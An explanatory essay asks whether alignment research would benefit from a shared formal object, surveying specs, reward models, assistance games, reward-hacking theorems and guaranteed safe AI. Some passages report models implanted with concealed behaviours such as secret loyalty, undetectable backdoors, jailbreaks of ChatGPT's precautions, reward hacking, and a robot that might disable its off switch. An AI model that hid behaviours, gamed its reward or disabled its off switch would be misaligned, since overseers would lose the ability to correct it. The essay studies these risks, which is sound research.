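# Would alignment research benefit from a single unifying formal object?

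## The parts of alignment research and what a shared formal object would be

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These models learn their behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions for each case, so someone has to decide what a model ought to do, train it to do that, and find out whether the training worked. Different groups of researchers do these jobs, using different concepts and measures. They have no single equation, theorem or score in which they all state their results, and they disagree about whether they should want one.

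Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that go by the name "alignment". Some researchers mean that a system reliably does the task its developer or user gave it. Others call a system misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, worsen undesirable social trends such as bias or misinformation. The phrase "AI alignment" itself dates from around 2016 and arose from a third concern, that a very capable future system might pursue its own aims and take control away from people. A formal object that perfectly captured one of these ideals could fail to address the other two.

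### Four kinds of work

A specification, or spec, is a statement of how an AI system should behave. It draws on company policy, public feedback, past failures and judgements about helpfulness and harm, and is usually a long document in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is built around a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the ranking with two requests. A model should refuse a user who wants help making a bomb, because no user can override the rule against it. It should generally go along with a user who asks for a comic insult, because the policy against abuse has a lower rank. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" that relies more on explaining reasons and includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

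OpenAI says a good spec sets a clear public target, which helps people tell whether a model's odd behaviour is intended or a mistake. Both companies concede that their models fall short of the documents.

Prose cannot train a neural network directly, because training needs a number. A reward model supplies one. Developers collect many pairs of outputs, with a verdict from a person or an AI system on which output in each pair is better, and fit a function r that gives a number to any output. In the usual set-up they choose r so that the probability of a judge preferring output A to output B comes out as

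1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by 2 points, it wins about 88% of the time. The developers then train the main model to produce outputs that r scores highly. A good reward model predicts verdicts that the developers held back from the fitting. It also has to stay accurate when used as a training target, which is harder, because training can steer the main model towards outputs that r overrates. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions. The scores therefore don't provide a common measure across laboratories, since a 7 from one laboratory's reward model isn't comparable to a 7 from another's.

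Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the numbers that pass through it as it processes a text) to arrive at claims, such as that a certain pattern of activations represents a certain concept. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, discusses several techniques, including "model diffing", which looks for differences between two models, such as one model before and after a stage of training. Another, "fuzzing", adds random noise to the activations to see whether the model then reveals information that it would normally withhold. If changing a pattern changes the behaviour as a claim predicted, that is persuasive evidence for the claim. But good results are harder to recognise here than in the other three kinds of work. Marks,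 who works at Anthropic, points out that the inventors of fuzzing and similar methods each measured success with a test they designed themselves, which makes the methods hard to rank.

An evaluation, or eval, tests how a model behaves or what it can do by putting it through a set of situations and producing a rate or a score. OpenAI, for instance, has a suite of scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible, and plots how well successive models comply with each section. A good result can mean either that the model did well or that the test was good enough to expose a model that would do badly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) pursued the second kind in *AuditBench*. They assembled 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as flattery of the user or a secret loyalty, which the models do not disclose when asked. They gave an automated auditor different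 sets of tools and compared how much each tool helped. Because the behaviours were implanted, the researchers knew what the auditor should find.

These four kinds of work feed one another. A spec guides the verdicts, the verdicts fix the reward model, the reward model shapes the main model, and evals and interpretability tools check the result. Anthropic has Claude itself do part of this work by ranking possible responses in the light of the constitution. But each stage produces a different kind of output. A spec is prose, a reward model gives a number, an eval gives a percentage, and an interpretability tool yields a claim about activations. This causes a problem in a case OpenAI describes, where a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. An eval close to the training situations would show a high score, while an interpretability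 tool might turn up something alarming, and the field has no agreed rule for weighing one finding against the other. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, see a deep division of this sort between researchers who work on behaviour and researchers who work on internal representations.

### What would count as a shared formal object

A formal object is a precisely defined mathematical or measurable thing that researchers can all refer to and compute with, such as a function, an equation, the setting of a theorem or a score. It is unifying if most researchers in a field express their work in terms of it, so that they can divide up the work and compare, combine and check their results.

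This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework" for model behaviour, but the document is not a formal object in this sense because nobody can calculate with it. A reward model is a formal object, but reward models do not unify alignment research because each laboratory fits its own to its own judgements.

People who want a unifying object for alignment usually have one of three precedents in mind. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has the value function, the total future reward an agent can expect from a given situation. Deep learning has the loss function, the number that training is meant to minimize. AI research as a whole has the benchmark, a public task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, on which researchers rank their methods.

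The proposals for alignment come in three kinds, and they ask for very different things.

An account of the goal would define mathematically what an aligned system should bring about, or what relation between a system and the people it serves makes it aligned. The account could be correct without showing how to build such a system.

A guarantee would be a theorem that a given system stays within stated limits under stated assumptions about the world, perhaps with a bound on the probability of failure. It would not require a full account of human values, because it could cover a single limit, such as "the system never does X". But X must be defined precisely, and the assumptions must hold in the real world.

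A score is a number that researchers measure and try to raise. Marks proposes scoring alignment auditing, the practice of searching a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, by how often an automated auditor succeeds on standard test cases. Researchers can use a score without first settling what alignment is, but its usefulness then depends on whether the test cases resemble the dangerous ones.

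The precedents do not correspond neatly to these three. Researchers who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, a rescaled form of the loss on text, so the quantity that training minimises also measures the field's progress. Marks concedes that the researchers' true goal is probably something else, such as networks that learn rich representations more efficiently. They trust perplexity enough that treating it as the goal does little harm, whereas alignment researchers have no number they trust that much.

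A shared formal object can help a field in four ways, and the value of a proposed object is roughly proportional to how many of these benefits it provides.

The most familiar use of a shared formal object is to compare methods. If two groups report the same quantity, a reader can tell which method did better, and debates over fuzzing and its rivals would no longer have to rely on separate tests.

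Combining results is more demanding. A mathematician can take someone else's theorem as a premise and build on it. The equivalent in alignment would be to derive a property of the finished system from a bound on a reward model's error and a result about the training procedure. Test scores can't be combined this way, because percentages from two tests do not together imply a further result.

A shared object can also let people divide the work, which is how a field absorbs large numbers of newcomers. Someone splits the problem into precisely defined parts, separate groups solve them without constant discussion, and the solutions fit together.

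Finally, it can let outsiders, such as a regulator or a sceptical academic, verify a result without trusting its author, by running the proof through a proof checker or repeating the test.

Prose documents already do a little of this. OpenAI says the Model Spec gives its research, policy and legal staff a shared vocabulary and gives critics a public reference point. So the case for a *formal* object has to rest on what documents cannot do, mainly combine results and support finer comparisons.

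### Paradigms, and why they are something else

Discussions of this question borrow heavily from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made "paradigm" a common word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, the idea grew out of a year Kuhn spent among social scientists at Stanford, starting in 1958. He noticed that they could not agree on the fundamental problems and practices of their disciplines, whereas natural scientists could. A paradigm is the set of shared concepts, methods and model solutions that organises a mature science, which the natural scientists had and the social scientists lacked. Before a field acquires a paradigm, rival schools work from different foundations, all facts look equally relevant, and researchers spend much of their effort arguing about basics. Afterwards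 they can take the basics for granted and solve puzzles.

Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, defines the label in *Pre-paradigmatic* to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, though they broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need explaining. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for newcomers that was circulating by the end of 2021, independent researcher John Wentworth compared alignment to optics before Newton, when every author had to rebuild the subject from the ground up and wrote as much for rival schools as about light. He concluded that newcomers must spend a lot of effort explaining their "frames", meaning their basic ways of seeing the problem, and that this kind of discussion is a necessary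 step towards a paradigm.

The researcher Thomas Kwa thinks this gets Kuhn wrong. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm wins because it solves a few problems that the whole group already regards as acute. This happens when someone produces a result that impresses even the other schools and so vindicates the frame behind it, not when the schools talk until they converge on an average of their frames. Kwa therefore advises alignment researchers to learn which problems the various camps consider important, and then to solve one of them with their own ideas.

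Kwa reads Kuhn correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives the same sequence: one school solves the shared problems in a particularly impressive way, its success draws adherents from the other schools, and consensus on fundamentals follows. A weaker form of Wentworth's point still holds, because a solution impresses only those who can follow it, and Newton needed Kepler's and Galileo's ideas before he could combine them. But Kwa's objection also applies, with some force, to formal objects. A definition that its author merely argues for is one more frame. It becomes shared across schools when somebody uses it to settle a question that researchers outside the author's own school wanted settled.

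Kuhn's scheme may also fit alignment research poorly. He wrote mainly about sciences that try to explain nature, whereas alignment researchers are trying to get a particular kind of machine built safely. Some of them find this difference reassuring because they think they agree on their goals and are confused only about how to reach them. The three ideals that Jha and colleagues describe suggest that researchers agree less about their goals than that.

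A paradigm is different from a formal object, and alignment could acquire either without the other. People who confuse the two tend to expect too much of an equation. After the critic Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book, he distinguished two main senses in a 1969 postscript. The "disciplinary matrix" is the background a community shares, including models, values, and symbolic generalizations (formulas such as force equals mass times acceleration). The "exemplars" are concrete solved problems that the community uses as patterns for finding new puzzles, attacking them, and judging solutions. Newton's second law is a formal object, but the Newtonian paradigm also included related laws, worked problems, techniques, and a trained sense of what a good answer looks like. Kuhn also counted Aristotle's analysis of motion as a paradigm, though it is mostly prose.

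### Where the views part

Supporters of a formal account of the goal hold that researchers cannot tell whether they are solving the alignment problem until someone states it mathematically. Supporters of a guarantee want proofs that a system stays within set limits, because testing cannot cover every situation. Marks and others who favour a score think the field mainly needs to know whether its methods are improving, and that a good enough score would show this.

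Other researchers oppose all three positions and would keep several approaches, or wait. Reis and La Cava want methods that differ enough not to miss the same failures, though they also want the field to share more models and resources. Jha and colleagues argue that a step towards one ideal of alignment can be a step away from another, and ask researchers to keep the concepts distinct. Großmann (2026) takes the most pessimistic position, arguing in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment presumes a stable, identifiable set of human values that may not exist, and that when someone does define the problem concretely, it has no solution.

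Much of this disagreement comes down to three factual questions. The first is whether alignment researchers lose much by working in different terms, or whether the variety is healthy in a young field. The second is what value functions, loss functions and benchmarks did for the fields that adopted them, and whether they came before the progress or after it. The third is how much damage a wrong object does. The two sides agree about this more than their arguments suggest. When Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Marks's proposal, arguing that bad metrics are worse than none, Marks replied that he strongly agreed with that point. But Marks thinks his own metric could become a good one, whereas Ngo expects any proxy that researchers design at this stage to be bad.

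## The case for a formal account of the goal

Calling a proxy bad means comparing it with the real goal, and people who favour a formal account want that goal represented in the mathematics. They usually represent it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a system takes, or a utility function, which assigns one to a whole course of events. Much of alignment research already presupposes such a function. When a developer complains that a reward model overrates an output, the complaint makes sense only if the output has a true reward lower than the model's score. Supporters propose to give this true reward a symbol and reason about it, even though nobody can write down its values. They can then ask how a machine should act while it is unsure what people want, as every real system is.

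### Assistance games

The version with the most work behind it comes from a group at Berkeley that includes Stuart Russell. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers which reward function would make those actions sensible. The paper identifies two faults in that technique as an account of alignment. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, the technique assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them, which rules out teaching. A robot would learn more from someone who explained the steps of making coffee and showed where the spare supplies are than from someone who made it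 as fast as possible.

Their replacement is a game with two players, a human and a robot. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that stands for whatever the human cares about. The first state and θ are drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human observes θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice, and receive the same reward. The best solution is the pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) that gives the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

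Because the human and the robot share the same payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though neither aim appears in the definition. In one example, they make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mixture, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If only the human's items counted, the human should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

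Games with private information are often intractable, but here only θ is private. The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, and the game reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduces the computation needed to solve this problem by a further exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. The optimal pair of policies still assumes that the human and the robot agree on everything beforehand, although designers can program only the robot.

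### Why an uncertain machine would keep its off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal changes this. Their robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

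Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is the better choice because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the human is rational, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next-best choice is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases and the expected loss avoided in the bad ones. These are 6 and 8 here, so the advantage is 6. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both kinds of case are possible.

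The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain whether the action is good. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring 9, and at complete certainty the advantage is zero. Human error then matters more. If the human makes the wrong call a fraction e of the time, deferring in the original example is worth 6 − 14e, so the robot should still defer to someone who errs up to 43% of the time. The more confident robot should stop deferring when the error rate reaches 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. They also point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it wanted to know, and then decide. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve these problems,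 because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them.

So the argument makes deference (part of what researchers call corrigibility) depend on doubt about θ and trust in the human's judgement, and a very capable system might have little of either. Supporters can correctly answer that a system that knows θ has no need to defer. But a system that is confident and wrong is dangerous, and the game does not rule out such a system if its designers gave it a bad prior or a bad model of how people behave.

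### One model for many kinds of feedback

The formalism is most useful for combining evidence about what people want. People provide this evidence when they compare two outputs, demonstrate a task, correct a robot's arm, give an instruction or reach for the off switch. Researchers had built separate methods for most of these. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the true reward.

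To fit a type of feedback into this scheme, a researcher has to specify two things. One is the set of options C the person was choosing from, which may be only implicit. The other is a "grounding" function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that the person picks option c is then proportional to

e^(β · r(ψ(c))),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best. For a comparison, C is the two outputs and ψ changes nothing. With β set to 1, the formula becomes the one that developers use to fit reward models. For a demonstration, C is everything the person could have demonstrated. For the off switch, C is pressing or not pressing. Pressing translates into "stay where you are from now on" and not pressing into "carry on", so the press amounts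 to a comparison between those two futures.

If each piece of feedback is independent once the reward is fixed, the robot can combine different kinds of feedback into a single estimate by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose crossing a rug is worth either −2 or +1, with equal odds, while standing still and taking a detour are both worth 0. The robot sets off across the rug and its owner switches it off. With β = 1, the owner would do that 88% of the time if crossing is bad and 27% of the time if it is good, so the odds that crossing is bad rise to about 3.3 to 1. If the owner later compares the two routes and picks the detour, the odds rise to about 11 to 1. The robot can use the same mathematics to choose which question to ask next. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

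This approach depends on the model of the human, however. Researchers don't observe the implicit set of options a person chose from, and if they guess it wrongly, they will draw the wrong conclusion from the choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### A test with 10^400 possible goals

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The blueprint is θ, and there are about 10^400 possible blueprints. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake.

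A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because nearly every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the block at each location and the person's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. Its assistant worked with a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training. It built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, as in the first stage of training a chatbot, built about 3% and saved the human four actions.

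Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and the expert human 4.0. The AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

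This is good evidence that the game can be solved at scale when the goal has a known form. It is weaker evidence that assistance games should replace current methods for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare against full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that uses reward models, because they saw no sensible way for people to judge a single step left or right. The training and test houses came from the same collection, and the reward was an exact count of blocks.

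One finding also counts against the usual model of human choice. The team built eight simulated humans. The two that approximately maximised reward predicted real players poorly, with errors more than three times those of models that imitated recorded play, and they produced the worst assistants. The best simulated humans combined imitation with planning. Jeon and colleagues' way of pooling evidence could still work with a better formula for human choice in place of the exponential one, but someone would have to find that formula for each new setting.

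Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how this would work for language models. Chat messages would be the actions, written task descriptions would be θ, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had done the task. In practice, the judge's verdict would be the reward, so the reward would again be a proxy.

### When the reward is slightly wrong

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Consider a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If its proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable. If it counts only the attic,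 the pair is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more. Small differences in the true values can also matter. A proxy that values all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would then choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone.

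Their main theorem is discouraging. If a set of policies contains some policy and all slight variations on it, a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum, over situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation multiplied by the reward for it. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of these frequencies. If the directions for two functions differ even slightly, some small change of policy increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other. The same result holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

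For a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. This result is of limited help with neural networks, because training adjusts their behaviour almost continuously. The 2026 paper also extends the problem to a machine with the right reward but an imperfect model of how the world works. On large sets of policies, such a machine can almost always rank a worse policy above a better one, so even a perfect formal goal would not remove this source of failure.

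The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable if a dishwashing robot could in principle lower its score by solving climate change, which no training run will discover. A hackable proxy may also be harmless in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, from a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and others, that is closer to what a developer fears. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts hacking only when the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

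*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite extreme, where optimisation is unlimited. In its setup, researchers check that an agent's value function is close to the human one and then let the agent optimise the world without limit. In the paper's railway example, an agent controls two switches, which have four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains crash. An agent can agree with them exactly on the first three and rate the crash 1.0. It passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and then it crashes the trains. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so one fatal error becomes a smaller fraction of the total as switches are added. If people rate no state as perfect, only complete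 agreement rules out such an agent.

In a continuous world the problem is worse, because no test that allows any error is strict enough. An agent's value function can match the human one nearly everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst possible state. Caring about the right things isn't sufficient either. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trades them off differently from its owners, may give up satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues prove that such agents exist, but make no claim about how often training would produce one, and they call their spiked function unnatural. They advise limiting optimisation, for instance with "quantilizers", which pick from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best.

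Supporters of assistance games can cite these results in their favour, but only for a robot that is still learning. Both papers identify problems with optimising one fixed function, whereas the robot in an assistance game is uncertain about the reward and might ask before steering towards a spike. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the human stops providing information, the robot's best policy is to maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible. That average is a single fixed function, so Skalse's theorem applies to it unless it ranks policies as the true reward does. Assistance games therefore give a reason to keep people involved throughout a system's use, and offer less protection to a developer who wants to train a model once and then let it run.

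### Whether preferences are the right target

A deeper objection is that there may be no θ to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most alignment research treats preferences as basic, although people construct them from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, when a choice comes up. A reward function records these preferences but not the reasons behind them, so it is a poor guide to what a person would say about a new kind of case.

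Some values may also not be measurable on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. The person may rank neither option above the other. A single number can represent that only as a tie, but a small bonus to one option would break a true tie, and it wouldn't settle this choice. Preferences also change when people learn more, adapt to oppressive conditions or decide to become different, whereas the assistance game defines θ as static. The game also has only one human, and Jeon and colleagues list how to combine several people's preferences fairly as an open problem.

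As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. This is closer to a published spec than to a reward function, though they also want formal tools, including logics of obligation and argument.

Defenders of reward can draw some of their answers from its critics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning suits narrow tasks like buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are willing to trade off their values. They also accept that uncertainty about the utility function may make a system with a broad remit safer, that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that any richer representation will face the same trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. A defender can add that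 θ need not be a list of likes and dislikes. Laidlaw and colleagues let it be any information that encodes the shared task, such as the tests a piece of code must pass, so it could also encode the norms of a role. The two camps also overlap, since Micah Carroll, a co-author of the critique, played the expert human assistant in the Minecraft study.

These replies preserve the mathematics but somewhat weaken the claim of universality. If θ encodes negotiated norms, the game leaves out the hard part, which is the negotiation itself. The replies also don't solve the problem of the person choosing between freedom and security, since the shared reward is still one number. It seems fair to conclude that assistance games describe well what it means to help one person with a bounded task, but that nobody has shown they can describe what a general-purpose system should pursue for everyone it affects.

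### What a reward function leaves out

This object fits reward models best of the four kinds of alignment work, because it explains what they estimate and how other evidence could improve the estimate. Even direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, assumes an underlying reward.

A game with one human covers specifications only partly. It can treat a written rule as evidence about the goal θ, as Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction, but it can't represent OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks several parties whose wishes may conflict. For evaluations, the game defines failure as the reward lost because the system misjudged the goal. Researchers can calculate this loss in Minecraft, where they have the blueprint that defines the goal. Outside such settings they don't know θ, so they can't calculate the loss and have to go back to a proxy.

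The theory of assistance games covers almost none of interpretability. An assistance game assigns value to policies, so two networks that behave identically in every situation receive the same value, whatever they compute internally. The formalism therefore gives researchers no guidance on what to look for inside a network. AssistanceZero comes closest to connecting the two, because its network has a dedicated output that predicts each block of the hidden house, and anyone can read its current estimate of the goal from that output. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the output and trained it on known blueprints. A chatbot has no such output, so if it holds a belief about what its user wants, researchers must find that belief in the activations, using tools that don't come from the theory.

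## The case for a formal guarantee

A developer who cannot write down everything people want may still be able to write down one thing that a system must never do. Supporters of a formal guarantee want a proof that the system will never do it, because they think testing is too weak to show this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that nobody can realistically find without knowing the trigger. And a good test result holds only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then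 that figure would no longer apply.

Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of civil engineering.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

They call their proposal "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts, and self-driving cars are one of their examples.

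| Part | What it takes in | What it gives out | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A situation and an action by the system | What could happen next, with probabilities where they are known | How traffic, pedestrians and weather behave in stated scenarios |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | Whether those events are acceptable | A rulebook in which some rules outrank others |
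| Verifier | The system, the world model and the specification | A proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation | A limit on how often the car breaks a rule in those scenarios |

Without a world model, a verifier can only check rules about a system's outputs, such as "never print this password". Checking a rule that nobody gets hurt requires a model of how outputs lead to injuries. Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do. The proof then has to hold for each possibility. If the list is too broad, though, it will be impossible to prove that any moving car is safe.

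Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system must be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it has no reason to optimize further. Under a reward function, a system can always seek more reward, and the results on reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues show what may go wrong when it keeps doing so. A specification can also include conditions that reward functions usually can't express, such as conditions about what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

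The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide, and the four existing kinds of alignment work can be placed in these rankings. A specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the published documents of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to belong there. Reward models are one way to learn a specification from data, but the data rarely single out one reward function, and people can't read the resulting model. Evaluations are low-grade verifiers. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 of 10 and a standard set of tests is at level 2, while a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

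The role of interpretability is less certain. Automated tests of a network's internal states rank above tests of its behaviour alone, and researchers might one day translate what a network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. But if the verifier can show that every output is safe, the scheme doesn't require anyone to understand the network that produces them.

The case for a formal guarantee is strongest on combining and checking results. If two redundant sensors each fail at most once in a thousand trips, and their failures are independent, both will fail on at most one trip in a million. Engineers can similarly build larger proofs from smaller ones, and an outsider can check the finished proof with a program of a few hundred lines.

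A formal guarantee is less useful for comparing systems. Two companies might each prove that their system causes harm at most once in a million uses, but if they used different world models and different definitions of harm, the two numbers wouldn't measure the same thing. The field would share the form of the claim, but each group would still choose its own world model and definition of harm.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

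The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme, initially directed by Dalrymple, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable safety-critical work, such as running a power grid, under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

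The programme has since changed. Dalrymple cancelled a planned round of funding for specialised machine learning because he thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. He expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon, he said in an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved £18 million from that work to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. It then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Eight projects now share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of working software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices, according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

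In the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, gives two reasons for the change: AI progress was faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new direction makes sense for a funder that wants results quickly, but it leaves the most doubtful part of the original idea largely untested. World models are easiest to write for software, because a program is already a formal object. Success with software would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital or an election well enough to prove things about it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software but denies that this substitutes for AI safety work.

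One strand of the programme aims at a unifying object. Engineers describe systems in many formal languages, including differential equations for physical motion and Markov processes for random change. Ammann wants a common foundation for expressing and combining them all, and warns that choosing one existing language would limit what the toolkit can cover. Her most ambitious comparison is with the relational model of 1970, the mathematical account of tables behind the database language SQL. A common foundation of this kind would give the field a shared language for stating guarantees, but leave open which guarantees to seek.

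### A family of requirements

Learning theory, the mathematics of when success on a sample carries over to cases outside it, offers a different kind of guarantee. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the subject among its alignment research areas in *Learning Theory*, because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in another setting. The classic framework, "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, deals with generalizing from observed examples to new ones under one loss function and one source of data. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) extends it to generalizing from observed requirements to new ones, in a framework called Aligned-PAC learning.

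The main example is a neural network that learns to drive by imitating people. Imitation is a flawed goal, partly because many people roll through stop signs. It also gives too little weight to rare dangers. Suppose hazards make up one moment in 10,000. On ordinary roads, model A predicts how far left or right a human would steer slightly better than model B does, and its loss is 0.001 lower. In hazards, A's loss is one point higher. A's average loss is still about 0.0009 lower, although A is far more dangerous.

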